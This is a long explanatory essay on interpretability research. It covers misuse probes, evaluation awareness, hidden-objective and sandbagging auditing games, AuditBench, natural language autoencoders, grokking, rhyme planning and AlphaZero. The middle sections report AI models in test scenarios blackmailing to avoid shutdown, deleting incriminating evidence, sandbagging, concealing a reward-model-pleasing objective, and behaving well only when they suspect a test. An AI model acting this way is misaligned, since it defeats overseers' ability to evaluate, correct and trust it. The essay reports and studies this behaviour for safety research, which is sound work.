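A newer probe does this job better than some language models. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe trained at Reflection AI on about a million labelled passages from long sessions in which AI agents used tools. It reads the activations at every token and keeps a running memory of the session. The probe detected 93.1 per cent of harmful passages, while Kimi K3, a general language model reading the text, detected 72.7 per cent, with both set to flag at most 5 per cent of harmless sessions in a calibration set. The probe ran on an extra graphics processor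 and reduced the system's output speed by only 0.6 per cent.

The comparison favours the probe somewhat, because it specialises in cyber misuse and was trained on labels that a language model produced using many calls per passage, while Kimi had only one call. When the limit on false alarms was strict, language models did better than the probe on standalone requests, which differ from the probe's training data. Training a model against an internal signal can also make that signal unreliable, and Alfano and colleagues leave open how reliable their probe would remain after such training.

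## Understanding for evaluating models before release

Before releasing a model, a company tests it in invented situations where the model could do harm. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses one in which Claude could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. If Claude doesn't blackmail anyone, the result is reassuring only to the extent that Claude would also hold back in a real company. A model may behave well only because it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness.

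Suppose a model misbehaves in 20 per cent of runs when it believes the situation is real, and never when it suspects a test. These numbers, and those that follow, are invented. In 100 runs, the model writes that it suspects a test in 80, suspects one without writing so in 10, and believes the situation is real in 10. It will misbehave about twice. Testers who count every run will measure a rate of 2 per cent. If they discard the 80 runs in which the model mentioned a test, they will measure 2 in 20, or 10 per cent, which is still half the rate at which it misbehaves when it believes the situation is real.

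Anthropic has already had to abandon some tests for this reason. In the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5 (the report a developer publishes with a new model), quoted by Willison, Anthropic withheld its full results on scenarios about blackmail, murder and framing someone for financial crimes. The model had often written that it was being tested, and Anthropic expected that it also suspected this in the other runs without writing it down.

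Researchers might use a model's activations to detect suspicion that the model doesn't mention, or to suppress that suspicion and see what the model does without it.

### Making Claude Sonnet 4.5 less suspicious

Anthropic tried both before it released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports that the model did nothing wrong in 100 scenarios that tempted it to misbehave, for example by deleting evidence against itself. Claude Sonnet 4 had misbehaved in about 11 per cent of them. But Sonnet 4.5 wrote in more than 80 per cent of its answers that the scenario looked like a test.

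The researchers trained an SAE on the model partway through its later training, then compared each latent's activity in an early version and the final one. On the test scenarios, latents for fake or fictional content were among those whose activity grew most. For the 100 scenarios above, the researchers measured activity only on the prompts, so the increase couldn't come from the model's own remarks about being tested.

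They also exaggerated the difference between the old and new models. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and they sampled from

amplified score = new score + α × (new score − old score)

With α = 1, the exaggerated model called one scenario a test, though Sonnet 4.5 had not. This suggests that Sonnet 4.5 had some suspicion that was too weak to appear in its answer.

Next, they steered against 14 directions. Ten were SAE latents, and each of the other four was the difference between the model's activations on a pair of prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". Subtracting that difference should make the model treat the situation as more real.

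| Test | Answers that mentioned a test, unsteered | Misbehaviour, unsteered | Misbehaviour, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tempting scenarios | Over 80% | 0 | 0 to 9%, depending on the direction |
| Sabotage of research, 50 prompts | 100% | 0 | Up to a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0 | 0 |

Google DeepMind overstates the case when it says that the tests had been measuring evaluation awareness instead of alignment. It also says that steering revealed misbehaviour at a rate of roughly 8 per cent, but only the most effective directions produced 8 or 9 per cent, and most of the others produced 5 per cent or less. On the sabotage test, Sonnet 4 had misbehaved more than 40 per cent of the time, so Sonnet 4.5 remained far better even when steered. Unless much of the model's suspicion that it was being tested survived the steering, most of that improvement was real. Zvi Mowshowitz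 reaches a similar conclusion in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, because the model also improved in tests that it couldn't have told apart from ordinary use.

### Is the direction itself to blame?

Steering may have caused the misbehaviour instead of revealing it. Suppose one neuron represents suspicion of a test, another represents reluctance to do harm, and the steering direction is (2, 1). Subtracting it reduces both the suspicion and the reluctance. The model would then behave worse even if its suspicion had never affected its behaviour.

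Anthropic's main control was to steer against ten random SAE latents with vectors of the same length. This reduced mentions of tests less than the vectors under study did and produced no misbehaviour, so a strong push in an arbitrary direction isn't enough to cause misbehaviour. But the control doesn't rule out a direction that mixes suspicion of being tested with reluctance to misbehave. The random vectors also matched only the SAE vectors in length, not the prompt-pair vectors, and Google DeepMind reports that a single prompt pair was the best method.

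Anthropic thinks a mixture is unlikely because neither the prompt pairs nor the texts that activate the latents mention good or bad conduct. The financial crimes test adds a little support, since a direction that simply made the model less scrupulous should probably have produced some misbehaviour there too, and none of the directions did.

The researchers also ran an earlier version of the model, without steering, ten times on each of the 100 scenarios and excluded the answers that mentioned a test. In the rest, the activity of the suspicion latents predicted slightly better than chance whether the model would behave well. Side effects of steering can't explain this result, but the latents accounted for only a small part of the variation in behaviour.

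Individual transcripts are ambiguous. In one, the steered model deleted incriminating files without discussing whether it should. Unsteered models that misbehave usually do discuss this, and Anthropic acknowledges that the steering may have damaged the model's reasoning. In another, the model trained a system on user data marked "Do Not Use" and wrote that this violated the policy, so it had evidently understood the rule. In most of the extra misbehaviour in Anthropic's longer audits, the model likewise went along with a harmful situation rather than pursuing its own aims.

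Researchers can check the method more directly on a model organism. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes training models to act differently when they are being evaluated. Researchers know how such a model acts when it doesn't detect an evaluation, so they can see whether steering restores that behaviour or produces something new.

Another option is to make the tests harder to recognise. Researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme gave an automated auditor system prompts, tool definitions and code from real deployments. In audits for reward hacking, this raised its average "realism win rate" from 4.6 to 32.8 per cent, without significantly changing how often the models cheated. More realistic tests avoid the side effects of steering, but these tests were evidently still quite different from real use.

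### A game with a hidden objective

Steering against suspicion helps only if the test would otherwise reveal the flaw. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic studied whether investigators could find a flaw that nobody had described to them. They trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it.

The hidden objective was to do whatever reward models score highly, even if users wouldn't want it. Reward models score a language model's answers during training in place of human raters. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how the team trained the model to pursue this objective. The model first read documents about a fictitious Oxford study, which claimed that all reward models share 52 strange preferences, such as liking chocolate in recipes. Further training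 then taught the model to act on 47 of them and to conceal that it was doing so.

The researchers left five preferences out of this further training to see whether the model had learned an objective or just 47 habits. According to chrisg777's notes on *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, the model exploited those five too, along with new ones described in a prompt. Concealment also followed from the objective, because one of the invented preferences was that reward models give very low scores to answers that admit to flaws in this kind of training (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025, *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*).

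| Team | Access | Found the objective? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Weights, training data and SAEs | Yes |
| 3 | Weights and training data, without SAEs | Yes |
| 4 | Conversation with the model only | No |

Every team that had the model's internals also had its training data, so the game couldn't show what the internals contribute by themselves. The third team's success shows that an SAE wasn't necessary. As Google DeepMind objected, some of the solutions amounted to text search, because the data included the documents about the Oxford study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later found support for this objection when they gave AI agents only the part of the data that contained those documents. The agents often searched for "reward model" and found the study almost immediately.

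The SAEs may have depended on the documents too. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) had AI agents play the game. A single agent won 13 per cent of the time, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42 per cent. Interpretability tools and data search were both important. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that these agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the invented documents and failed with one trained on other text. They suggest that the first SAE may have been little more than a complicated way to search for incriminating data.

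The replication by Sheshadri and colleagues, on a Llama model, is slightly more encouraging. Questioning the model in unusual ways stopped working once it had learned to hide its objective, but an SAE that had never been trained on the documents had a latent that activated wherever the model acted on one of the odd preferences. In the original Llama, however, this latent responded to chemistry and other technical text. The researchers also already knew what they were looking for, and they aren't sure a team of investigators would have recognised the latent's significance.

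### Tools that don't help the investigator

A single model organism may also favour a tool by accident. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, a bias towards Russia's interests, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. Half learned their behaviour from invented documents and half from example conversations. All were then trained not to confess, using either of two methods, one more effective than the other.

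An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and made ten guesses. It succeeded if any guess was right. The agent did this 16 times for each model with each set of tools.

| Tool, in addition to ordinary chat | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue plain text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Having it write the user's next message, with a helper | 53.2% |
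| Writing the start of its answer for it, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box. The leading one asks for plain text, which gave it an advantage on models that had learned their behaviour from documents. White-box tools helped mainly on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. On those models, five white-box tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models with the stronger training against confessing, they made the agent slightly worse. On the hardest models, no tool of either kind added more than 2.1 percentage points.

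Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool can bring up relevant evidence when researchers test it separately, yet fail to improve an agent's investigation. They call this the tool-to-agent gap. One reason is that agents don't use the tools enough. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain-text continuation without a helper, the agent never tried it. Tools can also distract agents. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads.

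The third reason is that evidence has to lead the agent to the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. The agent investigating it saw SAE latents for the format of competitive programming problems, an excellent clue, but went on to ask general questions about puzzles. It did better with a model biased against AI regulation. Latents about AI governance led it to ask about specific laws, and it found the bias in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 without the SAE. With each of two black-box tools, it found the bias in 15 of 16 runs.

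The gap may partly reflect a weak investigator, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect it to narrow as agents improve. The planted behaviours are also narrow and artificial. But a separate project, Anthropic's CHIVE system, suggests that the problem isn't limited to them. CHIVE finds unexpected behaviour in ordinary use and tests how edits to the prompt change it. Agents with tools for reading activations predicted the results of these tests no better than agents that had only read the transcript.

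### Turning activations into text

Much of an investigator's difficulty with an SAE lies in interpreting its output. The natural language autoencoders (NLAs) that Anthropic used in its incident investigations produce ordinary text instead. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build one from copies of the model they want to study:

1. The original model reads a text, and the researchers record its activations h at one token and one layer.
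2. The second copy, the verbaliser, receives h in place of a word in its prompt and writes a short description, z.
3. The third copy, the reconstructor, reads only z and tries to calculate the original activations. Its answer is ĥ.
4. Training adjusts the second and third copies to make the average of ‖h − ĥ‖² as small as possible.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, since the right answer is known. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement. It writes several descriptions, and training makes the ones that led to better reconstructions more likely. The researchers measure success by comparing the reconstruction error with the error from always guessing the average activations. If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the NLA explains 1 − 0.15/0.5, or 70 per cent, of the variation. The NLAs for Claude models reached 60 to 80 per cent.

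This objective doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable. Untrained verbalisers write nonsense, so the researchers first train them on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which was asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at a given point in a text. The readable style therefore comes partly from Claude's guesses about how a model thinks. The two copies might also have developed a private code. To check, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions or translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

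A description can still be wrong. One mentioned the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the text. Descriptions were more often right about themes than about details, and claims that appeared at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. Researchers can check a claim about the text by reading it, but they can't check a claim about what the model suspects this way, and such a claim may only be a guess.

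Anthropic therefore uses NLAs mainly to suggest hypotheses. During the audit before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, an early version sometimes answered English questions in Russian. One user had mentioned vodka, but the NLA's descriptions referred to Russian before that word appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". They suspected that some training examples paired questions translated into English with untranslated answers. They found such examples in the data, so the conclusion didn't depend on the NLA being reliable.

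A model's suspicion that it is being tested is harder to confirm. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counted an answer from Opus 4.6 as suspicious if the description of any of 50 randomly chosen tokens in it mentioned a test. By this measure, the model was suspicious in 16 per cent of tests for destructive actions while coding, although it never wrote that it was. The figure was 26 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and below 1 per cent in real conversations on Claude.ai.

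The measure also changed in the expected direction when the researchers steered the model towards or away from suspicion, and it mostly fell when they rewrote prompts to be more realistic. These checks are good evidence that it tracks suspicion, but they don't show that the percentages are right. If the descriptions wrongly mentioned a test at one token in 1,000, about 5 per cent of answers would count as suspicious, because the measure uses 50 tokens per answer. Such errors are rarer than that in real conversations, but they could be more common in text that looks like an exam. The measure can also be too low. On the blackmail test, it found less suspicion than the model had openly expressed, because the 50 tokens often missed the relevant passage. The researchers recommend using it only to compare tests or conditions.

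When the researchers withheld the training data, agents with an NLA found the hidden objective that Marks and colleagues had trained into a model in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts, compared with less than 3 per cent for agents with other tools. SAEs revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, while the NLA connected them to reward models. But the NLA worked at a layer where earlier research had located the idea of reward-model bias, and explanations from NLAs trained at a later layer didn't mention reward models. Without such research, auditors of a new model wouldn't know which layer to choose.

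Anthropic also used NLAs in its audit of Claude Mythos Preview. In May 2026, it planned to check for unspoken suspicion in later audits.

### What a clean audit can establish

An auditor who suspects a flaw can often confirm it, as Anthropic did when it found the faulty translations. To show that a model has no flaw, the auditor has to know how likely the audit would have been to find one. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a hidden objective, and that audits never raise false alarms. If the audit finds nothing, the remaining chance is

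0.1 × (1 − d) / (0.1 × (1 − d) + 0.9)

where d is the chance of finding an objective that is there. For a single one of Bricken and colleagues' agents, d was 13 per cent, and a clean result would lower the chance only from 10 to 8.8 per cent. With d at 42 per cent, the rate for the pooled agents, it would fall to 6.1 per cent. An audit that finds nine objectives in ten would lower it to 1.1 per cent.

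Nobody knows d for a real model. Researchers can measure it only for flaws they have planted, and in AuditBench it varied greatly with the planting method. The Sonnet 4.5 audit found no latents for deception or secrecy among those that had become more active, but Anthropic cautions that this doesn't rule out deception. An NLA might also miss information that a model can't put into words, such as the trigger for a backdoor.

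Auditors can be confidently wrong both when they flag a model and when they clear it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports a game in which the UK's AI Security Institute evaluated ten ways of detecting sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on tests. The auditors received five models, two of which were sandbagging. Using black-box methods and deception probes, they classified only one correctly. They were more than 90 per cent confident that each of the three harmless models was sandbagging, and described one of the sandbagging models as the only one that should be deployed. When they were also allowed to train the models, they classified two correctly. Evidence of a flaw therefore also needs an independent check, which in this case would mean getting the model to show the hidden ability.

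It is easier to support a narrower claim that something is absent. In January 2026, Anthropic tested its pre-release audit on two harmless models and three that it had trained to sabotage the company but not to hide what they were doing. A person working with an automated agent identified all three and flagged neither of the harmless models. Anthropic concluded that the audit would probably detect a current Claude model that was openly trying to sabotage the company.

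## Understanding for science

Some researchers study a network for scientific knowledge, rather than to fix it or decide whether it is safe to release. They may want general facts about how networks learn and compute, much as geneticists study fruit flies to learn about heredity in general. Or they may want facts about the world from a network that has mastered a subject, such as chess, better than any person. Researchers with the first aim should show that their findings hold in other networks, while those with the second have to show that their findings are true of the subject itself.

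### Adding on a clock

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, reverse-engineered a one-layer transformer that does modular addition, in which the count starts again after a fixed number. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 8 + 7 makes 3. The network does the same arithmetic with 113 in place of 12.

The network adds by rotating. It turns each number n into a point on a circle, with coordinates cos(wn) and sin(wn), where w = 2πk/113 and the whole number k is called the frequency. It then combines the two points using identities from school trigonometry:

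cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Finally, it gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

On the 12-hour clock with k = 1, each hour is 30 degrees, so 8 becomes 240 degrees and 7 becomes 210. The identities give

cosine of the sum ≈ (−0.5)(−0.87) − (−0.87)(−0.5) = 0

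sine of the sum ≈ (−0.87)(−0.87) + (−0.5)(−0.5) ≈ 1

The angle with cosine 0 and sine 1 is 90 degrees, or three o'clock. But 2 and 4 score 0.87, which is not far behind. A second frequency separates them. With k = 5, each hour is 150 degrees, and neighbouring answers end up far apart:

| Answer | Score, k = 1 | Score, k = 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 or 4 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
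| 1 or 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 9 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The correct answer now leads by 1 instead of 0.13. The real network used five frequencies. When Nanda and colleagues ablated those five, its performance fell to chance, and when they ablated all the others, its performance improved slightly. They also replaced the network's final scores with a weighted sum of the cosines above. The loss fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so the formula did the task better than the network.

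### What it explained about sudden generalisation

The researchers studied this algorithm mainly to explain grokking. They trained the network on 30 per cent of the possible sums. It soon got all of those right but did badly on the rest, which it learned only after about 10,000 passes through the data, apparently all at once.

Because the researchers knew the algorithm, they could track how it formed during training. They measured how well the network did using only the five key frequencies, and how well it did with those frequencies removed. Both measures changed gradually, well before the jump in performance on new sums. The network first memorised the training sums. Then the trigonometric circuit grew, while the memorised answers still interfered with it on new sums. Finally, weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights during training, removed the memorised answers. The jump came during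 this last stage, when the network already had the general method.

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) summarises a later finding by Zhong and colleagues that some networks add by a different method, which they called "pizza" to distinguish it from the "clock" above, and that one network can run several methods in parallel. The pizza method uses the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 7 and 8 is in the direction of 7:30, and the midpoint of 1 and 2 is in the direction of 1:30. Both lie on the same line through the centre, as does the midpoint of any other pair that adds up to 3 on the clock. So a researcher can't assume that the next network that learns to add will use the clock method.

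The circles themselves have held up better. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) works out the weights for a simpler network by hand, and those weights also produce waves that reinforce each other only at the right answer.

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023), Varma and colleagues proposed that the general circuit replaces memorisation because weight decay favours smaller weights, and the general circuit needs smaller weights to produce equally confident answers. When there are few examples, however, memorising them needs smaller weights. They therefore predicted that a network which had already grokked would go back to memorising if they continued its training on a small enough set of sums, and it did. Nobody had reported this before, and there is no reason that an explanation made up afterwards to fit the original jump would have implied it. Even so, *Clustering and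 Alignment* (2024) still described it as an open problem to explain how training produces these algorithms as thoroughly as researchers had explained the algorithms themselves.

### Planning a rhyme

No one has explained a large language model this thoroughly, but researchers have found mechanisms in these models that few people expected. Google DeepMind lists planning and the recognition of known names among the successes of partial understanding. Such a finding has to reappear in other models before it counts as knowledge about models in general.

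Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a line of verse about a man who saw a carrot "and had to grab it", and the model's next line ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, although Anthropic had expected it to look for a rhyme only at the end. The researchers could change the ending by suppressing these features and adding one for "green", but only if they did so at the line break. In a test on 25 poems, adding the feature for a chosen word made the model end its line with that word 70 per cent of the time. They found features for planned words in only about half the poems, so either their method missed some plans or the model doesn't always make one.

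Studies of open models agree that something like this happens, but disagree about where. Maar and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, report implicit planning in 23 models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Their evidence is that steering changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, could change the rhyme by steering the larger Qwen-3 models they tried, with 8 to 14 billion weights. But when they kept the words a steered model had written before the rhyme and let the model finish without steering, it went back to the original rhyme nearly 60 per cent of the time, so those words evidently did little to commit it to the new one.

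Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, separated what a model represents at the line break from what it uses. In the largest models of three families, a probe at the line break could predict the coming rhyme well. They then replaced the activations there with those from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B this switched the rhyme up to 63 per cent of the time, and five attention heads accounted for most of the effect. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B it had almost no effect at any layer. Those models kept attending to the last word of the first line, which is enough to find a rhyme without a stored plan. Size alone can't explain the difference, since the Llama model is more than twice as big as the Gemma one.

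Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tried to reproduce the original result in four small models, with 0.6 to 2.6 billion weights, and it didn't transfer. Steering changed the rhyme only when Jacopin applied it right before the rhyming word, where it could act on the output directly. Adding a word's feature at the line break made the model start the next line with that word in 703 of 720 samples, but didn't change the rhyme. Jacopin looked for features that promote a word, so the search could have missed a plan stored in some other form. But replacing all the activations at the line break, which doesn't depend on finding the right features, changed the rhyme in only 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when nothing was replaced. Jacopin regards this as a limit on the original finding rather than a refutation of it, which seems right, since Haiku is a far larger model.

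It is also unclear how far the finding applies to planning outside verse. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) reports a search for similar features in code and cooking that found none distinct enough to test. Rhymes may just be easy to study because rhyming words form neat groups. A model could plan a program in a way that doesn't break down into such groups, and this method wouldn't detect it.

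### Known and unknown names

Ferrando and colleagues found similar directions for familiar names in the larger Gemma 2 model and in Llama 3.1 8B, though steering had weaker effects there than in the smallest model. They also tried the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The latents for unknown names were active more often on these songs and the latents for known names less often, as the explanation predicts. This is a good test because release dates, not the model's own mistakes, determined which songs counted as unknown.

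Ferrando and colleagues found their latents with SAEs trained on the base model, yet the same directions controlled refusals in the chat model. Models are taught to say "I don't know" during later training, which seems to have connected this behaviour to a representation of familiarity that the base model already had. The persona features behind emergent misalignment suggest the same pattern.

The details vary between models here too. Steering towards "unknown" was almost always enough to make the smallest Gemma model decline to answer, but not Claude 3.5 Haiku. Models in general seem to represent whether they know a name and use this to decide whether to answer, but the circuit that connects the two may differ.

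### What reasoning training adds

The hybrid model that combined a base model with a reasoning model's sense of timing was an attempt to find out what later training adds. In the published version, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, went beyond backtracking. They used small SAEs to sort the sentences of a reasoning model into 5 to 15 kinds of step, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal, and trained a steering vector to bring out each kind in the base model. The two models then worked on a problem together:

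1. If both predict the same next token, the hybrid writes it.
2. If they disagree, the reasoning model's activations determine which kind of step should come next.
3. The researchers add the vector for that step to the base model, which writes the token.

On one set of maths problems, a base model with 32 billion weights got 61.1 per cent right, the reasoning model 95.8 per cent and the hybrid 81.8 per cent. The hybrid closed about 60 per cent of the gap between the other two. Across four such pairs of models and three sets of problems, it closed an average of 76 per cent of the gap, although the researchers steered only about 5 to 12 per cent of the tokens. When they used random vectors of the same length instead, the hybrid did worse than the base model. When they chose the kind of step at random, it closed only 20 to 28 per cent of the gap.

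Those four reasoning models were trained by reinforcement, which rewards a model for its own successful attempts. Four others were trained by distillation, in which a model learns to copy the written reasoning of a stronger one. The hybrid recovered only 11 per cent of the gap on average for these distilled models. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement mostly teaches a model when to use skills it already has, while distillation gives it new ones. They are less certain about distillation, because their vectors may have failed to capture what the distilled models do.

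The evidence for the first half is also limited. The researchers trained the vectors to make the base model predict the reasoning model's next token, so the vectors could have carried over some of the reasoning model's skill, though a handful of them can't hold much. All the tests were in mathematics.

An earlier experiment seems to contradict the claim that base models can already reason. Ward and colleagues, in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025), computed a direction for backtracking from a base model's activations. Adding it made the reasoning model backtrack, but not the base model. However, that reasoning model was a distilled version of Llama 3.1 8B, one of the pairs for which Venhoff and colleagues' hybrid recovered almost nothing. The two results are compatible if distillation taught the model to respond to a signal that the base model had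 but didn't use. If so, the claim is too general, and how much a base model can already do depends on the model and on what the later training requires.

### Learning chess from AlphaZero

Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without ever seeing a human game. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath and colleagues (2022) could still read many human chess concepts from its activations. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack, and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

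AlphaZero chooses a move by searching through possible continuations. For each chosen position, the researchers took the line of play it preferred and a worse line that it had considered, and recorded the activations along both. They then looked for a direction v, using as few neurons as possible, for which

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every move t,

where z⁺ₜ are the activations on the preferred line and z⁻ₜ those on the worse one. Such a direction might stand for the idea behind the preferred line, such as making a piece more active. It might also be an accident of that one position, or something every player knows, so the researchers filtered the candidates twice.

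The first filter tested whether another player could learn the concept. The researchers collected other positions where the same direction separated good lines from worse ones, and used some of them to train an early version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves. They kept the concept if the early version then improved on positions it hadn't seen. This removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. The second filter tested whether the concept was novel. The researchers tried to rebuild each direction from the main patterns of activation in AlphaZero's own games, and then from those in grandmasters' games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the closer match, which removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining candidates. This is an indirect test of novelty, because grandmasters could be familiar with an idea that is rare in their games.

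Each grandmaster first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, without any explanation in words, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

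Together they went from 13 of 52 (25 per cent) to 24 of 51 (47 per cent). They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because gains and losses spread like this imply a standard error of at least 0.3 if each concept counts as one observation. The improvement is still unlikely to be due to chance, but it is much less certain than the published standard error implies.

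In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, to provoke a pawn move that weakened the black king, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. That weakness made a queen sacrifice possible several moves later. Provoking a weakness is an old idea, but the grandmasters called some of these plans "something new" and "not natural". Schut and colleagues find it hard to say what the puzzles for this concept have in common, but the grandmaster went from solving none of four to solving two of four. If grasping a concept means recognising new instances of it, the grandmaster may have begun to grasp one that nobody can yet put into words.

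The study doesn't show that the concepts caused the improvement. As the researchers acknowledge, a strong player who has spent an hour with AlphaZero's solutions might just look harder for strange moves. The natural comparison is with a group that studies AlphaZero's solutions to randomly chosen positions. Schut and colleagues made this comparison for the early version of AlphaZero, which learned considerably more from positions chosen by concept. They didn't make it for the grandmasters, so we don't know whether looking inside the network helped people more than studying its games would have.

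A network may also hold knowledge that is harder to reach. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different network that plays chess at grandmaster level. Its early layers represented human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85 per cent accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 50 and 65 per cent in deeper layers. The deeper layers may use concepts of their own, or the same concepts in a form that is harder to read.

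### Checking a discovery against the world

A discovery in chess is easy to check, because a plan either works against strong play or doesn't. In medicine, a model can be right about its data and still mislead people about the world. In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues described a model that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It was simple enough for them to read directly, and it had learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk. This was true of the hospital records, because doctors often sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where they did well. A test on more records of the same kind would have confirmed the pattern.

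Looking inside the model revealed the asthma pattern, but people who knew how the hospitals worked had to explain its cause. A doctor who took the pattern at face value might have sent home the patients who most needed care. Researchers who find a biological pattern in a neural network also need information from beyond the training data to interpret it. Finding the pattern again in a second network trained on similar data shows that the data contain it, but researchers need new patients or an experiment to find out whether it is a fact about the disease.

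## What research yields when its hypothesis fails

Researchers sometimes spend years on a hypothesis before a good test shows it is wrong. In interpretability, the best-documented example is research on the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes reverse engineering as taking a network apart, working out what each part does, and testing the answers. Many researchers hoped SAEs would accomplish the first step, which would have made the other two much easier. In March 2025, a Google DeepMind team that had put a lot of work into SAEs made them a lower priority.

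### What researchers expected

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, thought it natural to suppose that some "basic set" of meaningful directions makes up a network's activations. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) suggests recovering such directions by looking for ones that can rebuild each activation from only a few of them. The hopes that grew out of this work amount to three hypotheses:

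- Activations split into a fixed set of meaningful units, which SAEs can find.
- These units give better probes, better steering and better unlearning (removing particular knowledge from a model).
- Larger dictionaries close the gap between the real activations and the SAE's reconstruction.

Bricken and colleagues were more cautious, taking no position on whether models really consist of features or features are just a convenient description. But they expected a good decomposition to let people monitor a network for a particular feature and change the network's behaviour predictably.

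An SAE first turns the activations x into a long list of latents f, then turns the list back into an estimate x̂:

f = ReLU(W_e(x − b) + c)

x̂ = W_d f + b

Each column of W_d is the direction of one latent. Training adjusts the matrices W_e and W_d and the constants b and c to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the total strength of the latents as a substitute for the number of active ones, which changes in jumps and so provides no useful gradient for training. This penalty also makes the SAE underestimate the latents. Suppose one latent should be 5, and λ is 2. Setting it to 5 gives no error and a penalty of 10. Setting it to 4 gives an error of 1 and a penalty of 8, for a lower total of 9. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, avoided this by dropping the penalty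 and keeping only the k largest latents on each input.

Neither version requires latents to mean anything. As Gao and colleagues point out, an infinitely wide dictionary with a latent for every possible direction could reconstruct every activation perfectly using one active latent, and nobody would learn anything from it. Researchers therefore needed some other sign of success. Bricken and colleagues spent quite some time looking for one that was easy to measure, but found nothing satisfactory.

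### The units changed with the dictionary

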